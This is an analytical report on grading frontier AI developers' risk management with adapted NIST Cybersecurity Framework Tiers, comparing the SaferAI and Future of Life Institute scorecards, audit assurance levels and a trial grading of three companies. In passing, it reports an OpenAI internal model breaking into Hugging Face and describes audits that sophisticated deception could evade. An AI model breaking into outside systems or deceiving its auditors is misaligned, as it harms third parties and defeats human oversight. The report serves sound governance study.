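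Ee and colleagues mapped each of the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 to the parts of NIST's AI framework it touched. The commitments covered most of Map and Measure, the functions under which a company works out what its systems might do and tests them. They covered very little of Manage, under which it acts on the results, and missed several parts of Govern, including those on accountability. The companies promised a lot of testing but didn't explicitly tie the results to any decision about deployment. The promise to protect model weights from theft didn't fit the AI framework at all, and Ee and colleagues thought the CSF suited it better.

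Ee and colleagues counted a category as covered if a commitment matched any item in it, and acknowledged that this was crude. Like METR's count of what safety frameworks contain, their analysis can show which subjects are missing but not how rigorously a company deals with the subjects that are present. A Tier would add that information. They did recommend a different sort of tier, which would rank AI systems by danger and require stricter measures at each higher rank, as in Anthropic's first policy.

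Their main recommendation was defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards against each serious risk so that no single failure leads to disaster. They illustrated it with an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process, and with three of its four safety mechanisms no longer working, only the last prevented an explosion. Neither NIST's Tiers nor the adapted ones require independent layers. A developer could apply a single filter to every model, review it every year and reach Tier 3 without any other safeguard. A grader who wanted to prevent this would have to add a rule about the controls themselves.

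Much of the later work compares developers with other standards. Both papers led by Ziosi, for example, start from the general risk management standards of the International Organization for Standardization. The closest precedent for adapting the Tiers is NIST's work on privacy. The draft *Privacy Framework 1.1* (NIST, 2025) keeps the CSF's structure of Core, Profiles and Tiers but applies it to problems that people might experience when an organisation handles their data. These problems range from embarrassment to economic loss and physical harm, and they can arise without an attacker. So NIST evidently sees no obstacle to using Tiers where an organisation's own product harms outsiders.

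The precedent has limits. A company that processes personal data can usually work out whom it might harm because it holds their records, while a developer can't list the future victims of a cyberattack. The privacy document was also still a draft on 5 November, according to Centraleyes' *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1* (2026), although NIST (2026) said the final version would appear in 2026.

### Who sets the target

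A grade describes where a company is, and someone still has to decide where it ought to be. NIST leaves that to the organisation and its own weighing of costs and benefits. This is reasonable for a shop that would bear most of the cost of its own break-ins. It is a poor way to set a target for a frontier developer, for the following reasons:

1. The company chooses its own Tier and moves up when the benefits exceed the costs.
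2. In working out the benefits, it mainly counts losses that it would bear itself.
3. If its model contributed to a catastrophe, most of the losses would fall on other people.
4. The company would pay for the more rigorous process, including any delay to its products.

A company could therefore do the calculation honestly and still choose a lower Tier than would be best for everyone.

Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. Suppose that moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3 would cost a developer $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving to everyone is

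(2% − 0.5%) × $1 billion = $15 million per year,

so the move is worth making. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected saving is $3 million, and it stays at Tier 2. It would have to bear at least two thirds of the damage before the move paid for itself. (The example assumes that a higher Tier does reduce risk, which needs evidence of its own.)

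The second premise is the easiest to dispute. NIST doesn't specify whose losses belong in the calculation, so a company could include everyone's, and some founders and staff care a lot about harm to outsiders. Reputation also gives selfish companies a reason to be careful. In the privacy draft, NIST notes that harm to individuals can then affect an organisation's brand and profits. But a company's reputation suffers only if people can connect the harm to its product, and criminals don't usually reveal which model they used. *Open Problems* lists techniques for tracing an output to a particular model, but Ziosi and colleagues say that fitting them into routine monitoring needs more research.

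Lawsuits have a different limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion contributed to $1 trillion of damage, it could cover at most 5%. The share of the damage a company pays for therefore tends to fall as the disaster gets bigger, so its incentive to prevent harm is weakest for the risks that safety frameworks mostly address.

A defender of self-chosen Tiers could also point out that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. If a model helps find a new drug, patients gain far more than the developer earns, so a company that thinks only of its own profits might be too slow to release a model as well as too careless. This is a fair objection to assuming that more delay is always better. But much of the difference between Tier 2 and Tier 3 is finding out how dangerous each model is, which anyone weighing a model's benefits against its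 risks needs to know.

In industries that can kill bystanders, companies don't normally make this choice themselves. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aviation accidents. Failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues also think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it can't easily account for harms to the public that nobody can price.

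### A common minimum

These objections apply to letting a developer choose its own target, not to the Tiers themselves. NIST advises moving up a Tier when mandates are greater, which allows for a target set by someone other than the developer. For example, a regulator could require every frontier developer to reach at least Tier 3 and let each decide whether to aim higher.

The CSF also includes Community Profiles, which need no regulator. A Community Profile is a published baseline of outcomes for organisations with shared interests, such as those in one sector or facing one type of threat, and each organisation can base its own Target Profile on it. Ee and colleagues mention existing profiles for manufacturing and election infrastructure. The election profile prioritises activities that support tasks such as maintaining voter registration. A profile for frontier developers might include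 keeping a complete inventory of models, testing each one before staff start using it, and monitoring customers for misuse.

A Community Profile is a list of outcomes, so it wouldn't by itself set how rigorously a developer has to pursue them. It would also need a minimum Tier. Whoever writes it could set one by copying the adapted Tier 3 descriptions into the profile, much as an organisation in NIST's guide to the Tiers records Tier 2 characteristics in its own Profile. A minimum of Tier 2 would probably be too low, since it would let companies leave their internal models untested.

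A shared minimum would ease competitive pressure. A developer that wants to test more thoroughly may worry about losing customers to a faster rival, but less so if the rival has to meet the same standard. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. But a Community Profile is voluntary, so the rival may decline to use it. Even if every developer adopted it, they could agree on a minimum that suited them but left outsiders at risk, so it matters a lot who writes it. Ee and colleagues suggested that either NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should establish which activities matter most for developers. NIST seems the better choice for setting a minimum, because the Forum's members would be writing their own rules.

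A regulator could compel the reluctant companies, but it would rely on them for much of its information, and they might try to get around the definitions. If the minimum applied only to "frontier" models, for example, a developer could try to keep a model just outside the definition. A minimum Tier is also weaker than the aviation rule it resembles because it doesn't limit how often disasters may happen. A regulator would have to set that limit as well.

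### When to stop

Neither NIST's Tiers nor the adapted ones contain a condition for stopping work. A developer at Tier 4 could correctly forecast that its safeguards will be inadequate for its next model, report this to the board, increase the safety budget and train the model anyway. NIST's description requires the developer to adapt in a timely and effective manner, but a company can argue for a long time that it is doing so.

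Stopping does appear elsewhere in the CSF, among the four ways NIST lists to handle a negative risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. A developer could avoid a risk by not training a model or not deploying it. Mitigation, if it works, also protects outsiders. Transferring the risk, for instance by buying insurance, changes who pays for the damage without making it less likely. A developer that accepts a risk is mostly accepting it on behalf of other people. NIST expects an organisation to describe which responses are appropriate but doesn't specify when to choose one over another.

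In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a company settle this in advance by listing its options, including stopping development and withholding a release, and tying each to particular results of its risk evaluation. Ee and colleagues likewise accept that developers may need to delay deployment until they have adequate safeguards. A grader could record separately whether a developer has such a rule and who can invoke it. If Tier 3 required the rule, a company that tests every model carefully but has no stopping rule would get the same grade as one that tests only its public releases.

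The rule also has to apply early enough. Ee and colleagues note that a nuclear plant can return to a safe state by shutting down. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't switch off copies that someone has stolen or that it has published for download. For those models, the last chance to avoid the risk comes before the weights leave the company. If the danger is theft, that may mean deciding not to train the model.

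## The evidence a grader can see

A developer can write a good rule, follow it, and still suffer the harm it wanted to prevent. Suppose a company's written policy forbids staff to use a new model until a testing team has checked how well the model can hack. The company's practice is what staff do in the week before a launch, when the engineers want the model and the testers are behind schedule. The result is whether the check catches dangerous models and keeps them from doing damage.

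A company's written policy, its practice and the quality of its tests don't always match. A small team might check every model out of habit without ever writing a rule, while a larger company might follow its written rule exactly but use a test so easy that any model passes. The adapted Tiers mix policy and practice. At Tier 3, for example, a written policy binds the whole company, and the company follows it. A grader can check the first by reading the policy, but not the second.

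Safety frameworks are evidence of policy. A model card, which describes a new model and the tests its developer ran, is the developer's own account of its practice on that model. Outsiders can also test a released model, which shows how well its safeguards work but not how the company treats the models it keeps for its staff. Public incidents are evidence about results, but they reveal failures, such as when one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and nobody hears about the attacks that a filter prevented. A grader needs interviews and internal records to find out what people inside a company do from day to day.

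### Grading the documents

When only four companies had published safety frameworks, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria. They grouped the criteria by what a grader wants to know:

- Effectiveness: would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it? The criteria are credibility and robustness.
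- Adherence: is the company likely to stick to it? The criteria are feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which means giving the responsible staff enough resources and independence.
- Assurance: can outsiders tell? The criteria are transparency and external scrutiny.

This is close to the distinction between policy, practice and result, but the grades are mostly forecasts. A company could get an A for effectiveness while ignoring its framework completely. For adherence, graders look for things like clear ownership and internal monitoring, which make compliance more likely but don't show that anyone complied. Alaga and colleagues suggested that graders could use expert surveys, rounds of grading and discussion, or audits with access to confidential information. They preferred separate grades for the seven criteria because a single score would lose important nuances, and they warned that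 graders might struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. They illustrated the rubric with hypothetical frameworks and did not grade real ones.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the twelve published frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, later revised). It took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0% to 100%. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked that they had treated the companies consistently.

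In the revised version, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 50% in any of the four dimensions. The standard is deliberately demanding, so 34% doesn't mean Anthropic does a third of what it should.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. If one company scored 75% and 25% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 25% and 75%, each would average 50% but the composite would score 75%. The composite of the real frameworks scores 54%, three times the median.

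The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the composite 75%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the median is 17% and the composite only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the two gaps have different causes. In governance, AI developers could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had. In risk analysis, perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure a frontier model's risk well enough to compare it with a numerical limit.

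The adapted Tier 3 requires a policy that names who decides and who checks. The governance scores show that companies tend to have the first part but not the second. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but seven score zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer is also zero.

The composite is probably somewhat too optimistic. Scoring involves judgment, and taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select the scorers' most generous mistakes. Some of the best provisions also come from companies that may never need to use them. On 16 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in capability. They note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious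 promises easier to publish. One of these companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and set the highest score for external audit. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

### Promises that weakened

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that had a role in its decisions, but its new version referred instead to an "appropriate governance function".

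These revisions don't prove that either company became less careful. A company might remove a promise because it learned it was a bad one, or it might change only what it discloses. But neither company explained these changes, so outsiders can't tell. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which gave extensive reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Even good reasons don't restore the earlier promise, so a grader should compare the old and new versions as well as check the dates.

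Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down, and that reasonable scorers might disagree about vague passages. They also note that they scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, so a company could earn points for capability thresholds set so high that nothing would trigger them. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

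The scale has a related problem. One of the conditions for a score of 75% is "Implementation appears thorough with minor gaps remaining". Someone who reads only the framework can judge how thorough the company's plans are, but not whether it has carried them out, so the scores are best understood as grades for written policy.

### Evidence about practice and results

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public information on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It also sent them a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains covering 37 indicators, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades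 within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

Three of the domains roughly match policy, practice and results. Safety Frameworks covers companies' published policies, which the panel grades itself using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. Risk Assessment covers the tests companies have carried out, including whether independent experts could examine a model before its release. Current Harms covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", such as scores on safety benchmarks and the record of serious incidents.

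The other domains mix policy with practice. Governance and Accountability, for instance, covers a company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy, and how it has treated people who spoke up. The panel thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former insider from disparaging it. Outsiders could compare policy with practice in that case because the dispute had become public.

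Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28), Google DeepMind with a C (2.01) and Meta with a D+ (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades make some small differences look larger. They appear to be rounded down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though the institute prints OpenAI's grade as C+ in one passage.

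A company's grades can vary a lot between domains. Alibaba Cloud got an F for Risk Assessment but a C- for Current Harms, where the panel found its benchmark results better than expected. Anthropic's grades ranged from a B+ for sharing information to a D+ for Existential Safety, which covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. That D+ tied for the highest grade in the domain.

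The separate domains are more useful than the average for grading by Tier, because a few indicators have little to do with how rigorously a company manages risk. Under information sharing, for example, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, though a careful company might refuse to do either.

The evidence on practice also comes largely from the companies. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It couldn't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. This gap is awkward for anyone applying the Tiers, because the CSF fits weight protection better than any other part of a developer's work.

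The evidence on results has a different weakness. A benchmark shows how a model behaves on a fixed set of questions, but it does not show that fewer people come to harm. The institute treats benchmark performance as a floor and says that its measures probably understate the harm. Those measures also mostly concern harms that have already happened, whereas safety frameworks mainly address catastrophes that have not yet happened.

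### Why Google DeepMind's grades differ

SaferAI's scorers ranked Google DeepMind just below Meta, while the institute's panel ranked it well above.

| Grading | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues: overall | 20% | 21% |
| Stelling and colleagues: governance | 12% | 15% |
| Future of Life Institute: Safety Frameworks | C | C- |
| Future of Life Institute: Governance and Accountability | C- | D+ |
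| Future of Life Institute: Risk Assessment | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute: Current Harms | C | D- |
| Future of Life Institute: overall | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

Most of the difference comes from what the graders looked at. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for describing in detail how its models might lead to a catastrophe, and they marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The panel also considered tests, research and incidents. Google DeepMind had documented much more testing than Meta. Meta's record on current harms included a jury finding of $375 million over children's safety. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard that considers more than the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

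The Safety Frameworks row needs another explanation, because the panel used SaferAI's indicators and still put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. The panel's evidence ran to June 2026, about eight months later than the frameworks in SaferAI's original study, and its members chose their own weights. For instance, they criticised Meta's treatment of chemical and biological risks, which one member considered a severe threat. Meta's lead in SaferAI's study was also only one percentage point, which is not strong evidence that its framework was better.

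The two governance grades are even harder to compare. SaferAI grades what a company's framework says about risk owners, committees and audits. The institute also considers the company's legal form and its treatment of whistleblowers, so Google DeepMind could rank third from bottom among twelve companies in one and third from top among nine in the other.

Both groups noticed the same gap. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify which bodies govern its decisions, and the Future of Life Institute reported that it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. This finding holds whichever overall ranking is right, and it bears directly on whether the company has a Tier 3 policy.

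### What inside access adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can support. The levels rate the audit, not the developer. An auditor with deep access might become very confident that a developer's safeguards are poor, so a developer could undergo an AAL-3 audit and be graded Tier 1.

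| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | At least several months; partial access to models' inner workings; decision records; interviews across departments | Careless practice; departures from policy in the areas they examine; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they don't sample; long-running concealment |
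| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; significant safety gaps; large undisclosed training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to compromise the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

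For someone grading by Tier, the most important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditors test a model themselves but rely largely on what the company tells them about its internal workings. At AAL-2, they read release checklists and records of decisions, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and ask staff in different departments how decisions are really made. They could then confirm, for example, that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model.

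Even an audit covers only what the auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The flagship product might have excellent safeguards while an internal version with wider permissions has few. A company might protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its weights exposed. It might also change a filter the week after the auditors leave, which would make an accurate report misleading.

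Sampling has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a developer has 40 internal models and skipped the required test on four of them. An auditor who checks ten at random will miss all four with probability

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

The auditor has a 30% chance of finding a perfect record. This assumes that the company has handed over a complete list of its models, since the auditor can't sample a model that isn't on it.

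In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 audits feasible and expected AAL-2 audits to be feasible by mid-2026, given some investment. They thought the two higher levels might be ready in 2027 at the earliest. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Most outside evaluators had far less access, often no more than an ordinary user, and mainly tested models, with much less attention to how companies made decisions.

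Auditors can have access to a developer without the public learning what they found. Developers can influence what outsiders assess, when they assess it, and what they publish. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. An audit that a company can suppress is still useful to the company, but a grader who sees only published audits may get too favourable an impression.

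### Which Tier descriptions public documents can settle

The table takes the main descriptions from the adapted Tiers and sets out how far a grader could get with public documents alone.

| Description | From public documents | What else a grader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2: management has approved thresholds and safeguards for particular threats | Yes | Nothing |
| Tier 2: the company tests the models its rules cover | On the company's word | Test records, or a repeat of some tests |
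| Tier 3: a written policy binds the whole company and names who decides and who checks | Yes | Nothing |
| Tier 3: the company reviews the policy at least once a year | Mostly, from dated versions | Records of reviews that led to no change |
| Tier 3: the company follows the policy | Breaches only | An AAL-2 audit for the areas it examines |
| Tier 3: skilled staff apply the same methods to every model, including internal ones | No | Interviews, a full inventory and test records; AAL-3 to be fairly sure the inventory is complete |
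| Tier 3: contracts set minimum safeguards | Only if the company publishes its terms | The contracts |
| Tier 4: the board uses a forecast and a stated risk tolerance | The tolerance, if the company publishes it | Board papers and the dated forecast |
| Tier 4: the company revises its safeguards after forecasts and incidents, and checks old forecasts | Only what the company chooses to publish | Internal records from before and after |

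A grader who has only public documents can confirm the written parts of Tier 3 but not the Tier itself. The adapted rule requires a company to do everything a Tier describes, and each column at Tier 3 describes at least one thing the company must do in practice. NIST's original Tier 3 would be even harder to confirm because it also requires accurate monitoring.

A grader can more easily use public evidence to rule a Tier out than to confirm it, because one clear exception disproves a claim about every model or every decision, while confirming the claim means checking them all. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. That counts against the description "the company follows it". A grader would have to decide in advance whether a company loses the Tier after a single breach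 or can keep it by admitting and correcting the lapse.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after a period of broad internal use. This doesn't show that OpenAI fell short of the Tier 3 description, because its own staff might have tested the model earlier. OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. If graders marked it down for this but gave the benefit of the doubt to companies that disclosed nothing, developers would have a reason to withhold such information.

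How much a grader can infer from a developer's silence depends on how readily companies publicize good practice. Suppose half of all developers test their internal models, and none of the others claims to. If 80% of those that run the tests say so publicly, a developer that says nothing has a 17% chance of running them. If only 20% say so, the chance is 44%, not much below the initial 50%. Companies have good reasons to keep some practices quiet, especially in security, so a grader can infer less from silence about how they protect their model weights than from silence about whether they have a board committee.

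Stelling and colleagues gave low scores where companies said nothing about a practice because, they say, their criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly. That is reasonable when grading a document, but a Tier describes the company, so a grader should record "unknown" where the public evidence runs out. For a developer with a good framework, credible model cards and no publicly known breaches, the accurate grade from public documents would be "at least Tier 2, with Tier 3 not shown". Writing only "Tier 2" would wrongly imply that the grader had found the company's practice to fall short of Tier 3.

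## A trial grading of three developers, and what the numbers allow

The grades in this section illustrate how the adapted Tiers work and are not a verdict on the companies. They cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Zhipu AI (a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai). They are based only on public evidence, which runs to early December 2026 for Anthropic, October 2026 for OpenAI and 3 June 2026 for Zhipu.

Public evidence often leaves several Tiers open, so each grade is a range. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) similarly grades released AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, on a scale of eight levels. If the judges have not seen the files they need to choose a level, the result is "undetermined", with a range. This happened to 12 of the 30 agents in the trial.

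| Developer | Column | Tier shown | Higher Tiers still possible | Stricter reader's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Governance | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Management | 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Governance | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Management | 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| Zhipu AI | Governance | Undetermined | Any | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | Management | Undetermined | Any | 1 |

"Possible" means only that nothing public rules the Tier out. The stricter reader gives a single Tier because they think the doubts described below rule out the higher ones. The Tier 2 grades for management also rely on the companies' own statements that they ran the tests they describe.

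### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) meets the written part of Tier 3 governance. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision to go ahead afterwards. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic therefore doesn't meet Tier 4 as worded, in which the board sets launch dates.

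It is harder to tell whether Anthropic follows the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its own compliance and listed four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without clearly having the right to.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and counting the best attempt.
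- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. A Tier 3 company should look for its own lapses and report them, so they don't lower Anthropic's tier in the main grading. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by extending the deadline to six months. It argued that the shorter interval produced rushed, lower-quality tests, which may be true, but the change also made the rule easier to follow.

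A stricter reader would grade no higher than Tier 2 because the policy doesn't clearly separate the person who decides from the person who checks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, interprets the policy when its meaning is disputed, and receives reports of violations. Staff can take a complaint to another executive instead, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer, but these protections depend on somebody complaining.

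The evidence on management is incomplete for internal models. A Risk Report has to cover every model Anthropic has released, but it has to cover an internal model only if the company decides the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models in earlier reports. Other internal models can be left out, and an outsider can't tell whether the company tested them in the same way. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does include sections on how the company reviews a model before internal use, on models other than the two it mainly assesses, and on the limitations of its monitoring. So a review process exists, but a grader would need the company's inventory of models to find out whether every model went through it. A stricter reader would give Tier 2 until someone outside the company had checked this.

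Anthropic also shows a hint of Tier 4. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It said it had moderate confidence of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. Tier 4 requires a developer to make dated predictions about the abilities of its next model and later check them, whereas this prediction was about a safeguard.

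### OpenAI

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so this grade applies to the version that Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Staff compile one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee can ask for information, reverse a decision or order a different course.

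On paper, OpenAI names both who makes decisions and who checks them, but its leadership can also make decisions without the advisory group taking part. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group. A stricter reader wouldn't count a check that the leadership can skip, and would give Tier 2. The main reason not to grade that low is that the board committee can reverse decisions made without the advisory group, provided it learns about them in time.

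OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers bears on the same question. The company announced the dismissals on 9 October, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

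If OpenAI's account is right, it enforced a written policy on senior technical staff, as a grader would expect at Tier 3. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished people for helping an outsider check its work, and it would be hard to give it Tier 3 for governance. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, so the main grade stays the same. It would help a grader to see the text of the information policy, METR's record of what it received and had permission to receive, and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared comparable information for reasons unrelated to safety.

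Even if OpenAI's account of the three dismissals is accurate, they may harm safety. An engineer deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a worrying test result has to guess what the company will tolerate, and the dismissals may make that engineer less willing to speak up. A grader could test for this by interviewing staff in confidence, but not by reading published documents.

On management, OpenAI tests its models against its thresholds and has acted on the results, as with Astra. A stricter reader would rule out Tier 3 because the company's new monitoring was not running on the internal model that broke into Hugging Face. The main grade leaves Tier 3 open because OpenAI may have applied one method to all its models and got the wrong answer for this one, which would be a failure of accuracy but not necessarily of consistency. This reading is generous, and it would not help OpenAI under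 NIST's original wording, which specifies accurate monitoring.

### Zhipu AI

Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. It was one of six signatories that had not published one when Stelling and colleagues assessed the field. It still had none when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The institute also found no clear governance structure and no channel for whistleblowers.

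Zhipu is not necessarily at Tier 1. Tier 1 governance means that nobody has approved a policy on severe risk, and a company can have an internal policy that it doesn't publish. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) describes a startup that had working procedures for AI ethics but feared a grader would overlook them because it had not turned them into written company-wide policies. The paper asks graders to record whether they found no evidence that a company does something or found evidence that it doesn't.

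Some evidence counts against grading Zhipu at Tier 1 for management. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and with measures against threats from the internal use of its models. Zhipu also answered the institute's survey, which Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. None of this shows that Zhipu tests its models for dangerous abilities, so it isn't enough for Tier 2.

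Zhipu's silence is some evidence of a low Tier. A company that never promised a framework might not publish such documents at all, but Zhipu made a public promise that even a mediocre policy would have kept. The most likely explanation is that it had no policy it was willing to publish. A grader forced to guess should therefore guess a low Tier. The published grade should still be "undetermined", because readers will take "Tier 1" to mean that someone examined the company's internal practices and found them improvised.

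The institute says its rating of Zhipu largely reflects Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership on safety. The adapted Tiers leave unclear how to grade a developer that applies state rules strictly to every model but has no risk policy of its own. If those rules covered severe risks, the developer's practice could be as consistent as Tier 3 requires. But nobody at the company would be responsible for dangers the regulator had missed, so it would be reasonable to require the company to have its own policy.

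### When a company properly approves a weaker promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained an unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models until safeguards were adequate. Since February 2026, the company's commitment to delay has depended partly on its rivals. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument for safety and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but may not delay.

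A grader could count this change for or against Anthropic. The argument in its favour is that Tier 3 requires a company to review its policy, and Anthropic did. The board approves the policy and consults the trust about changes. The company published its reasons, kept the old version online and keeps a log of revisions. A developer that left a promise in its policy after it stopped expecting to keep it would look better on paper but be less honest.

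The argument against the change is that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping becomes hard. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the retreat from pause commitments at several companies, including Anthropic, a "moving goalpost". If a board can remove any rule that is about to bind, the rule never really constrained the company, however carefully the board deliberated.

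Both arguments are sound, and the Tier descriptions give no basis for choosing between them because they don't specify whether a company should adapt by raising its standards or lowering them. A company that forecasts inadequate safeguards for its next model, and responds by lowering the standard they must meet, satisfies the wording of Tier 4. Anthropic's explanation is uncomfortably close to this. It wrote that it feared pausing alone while less careful rivals carried on, and that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

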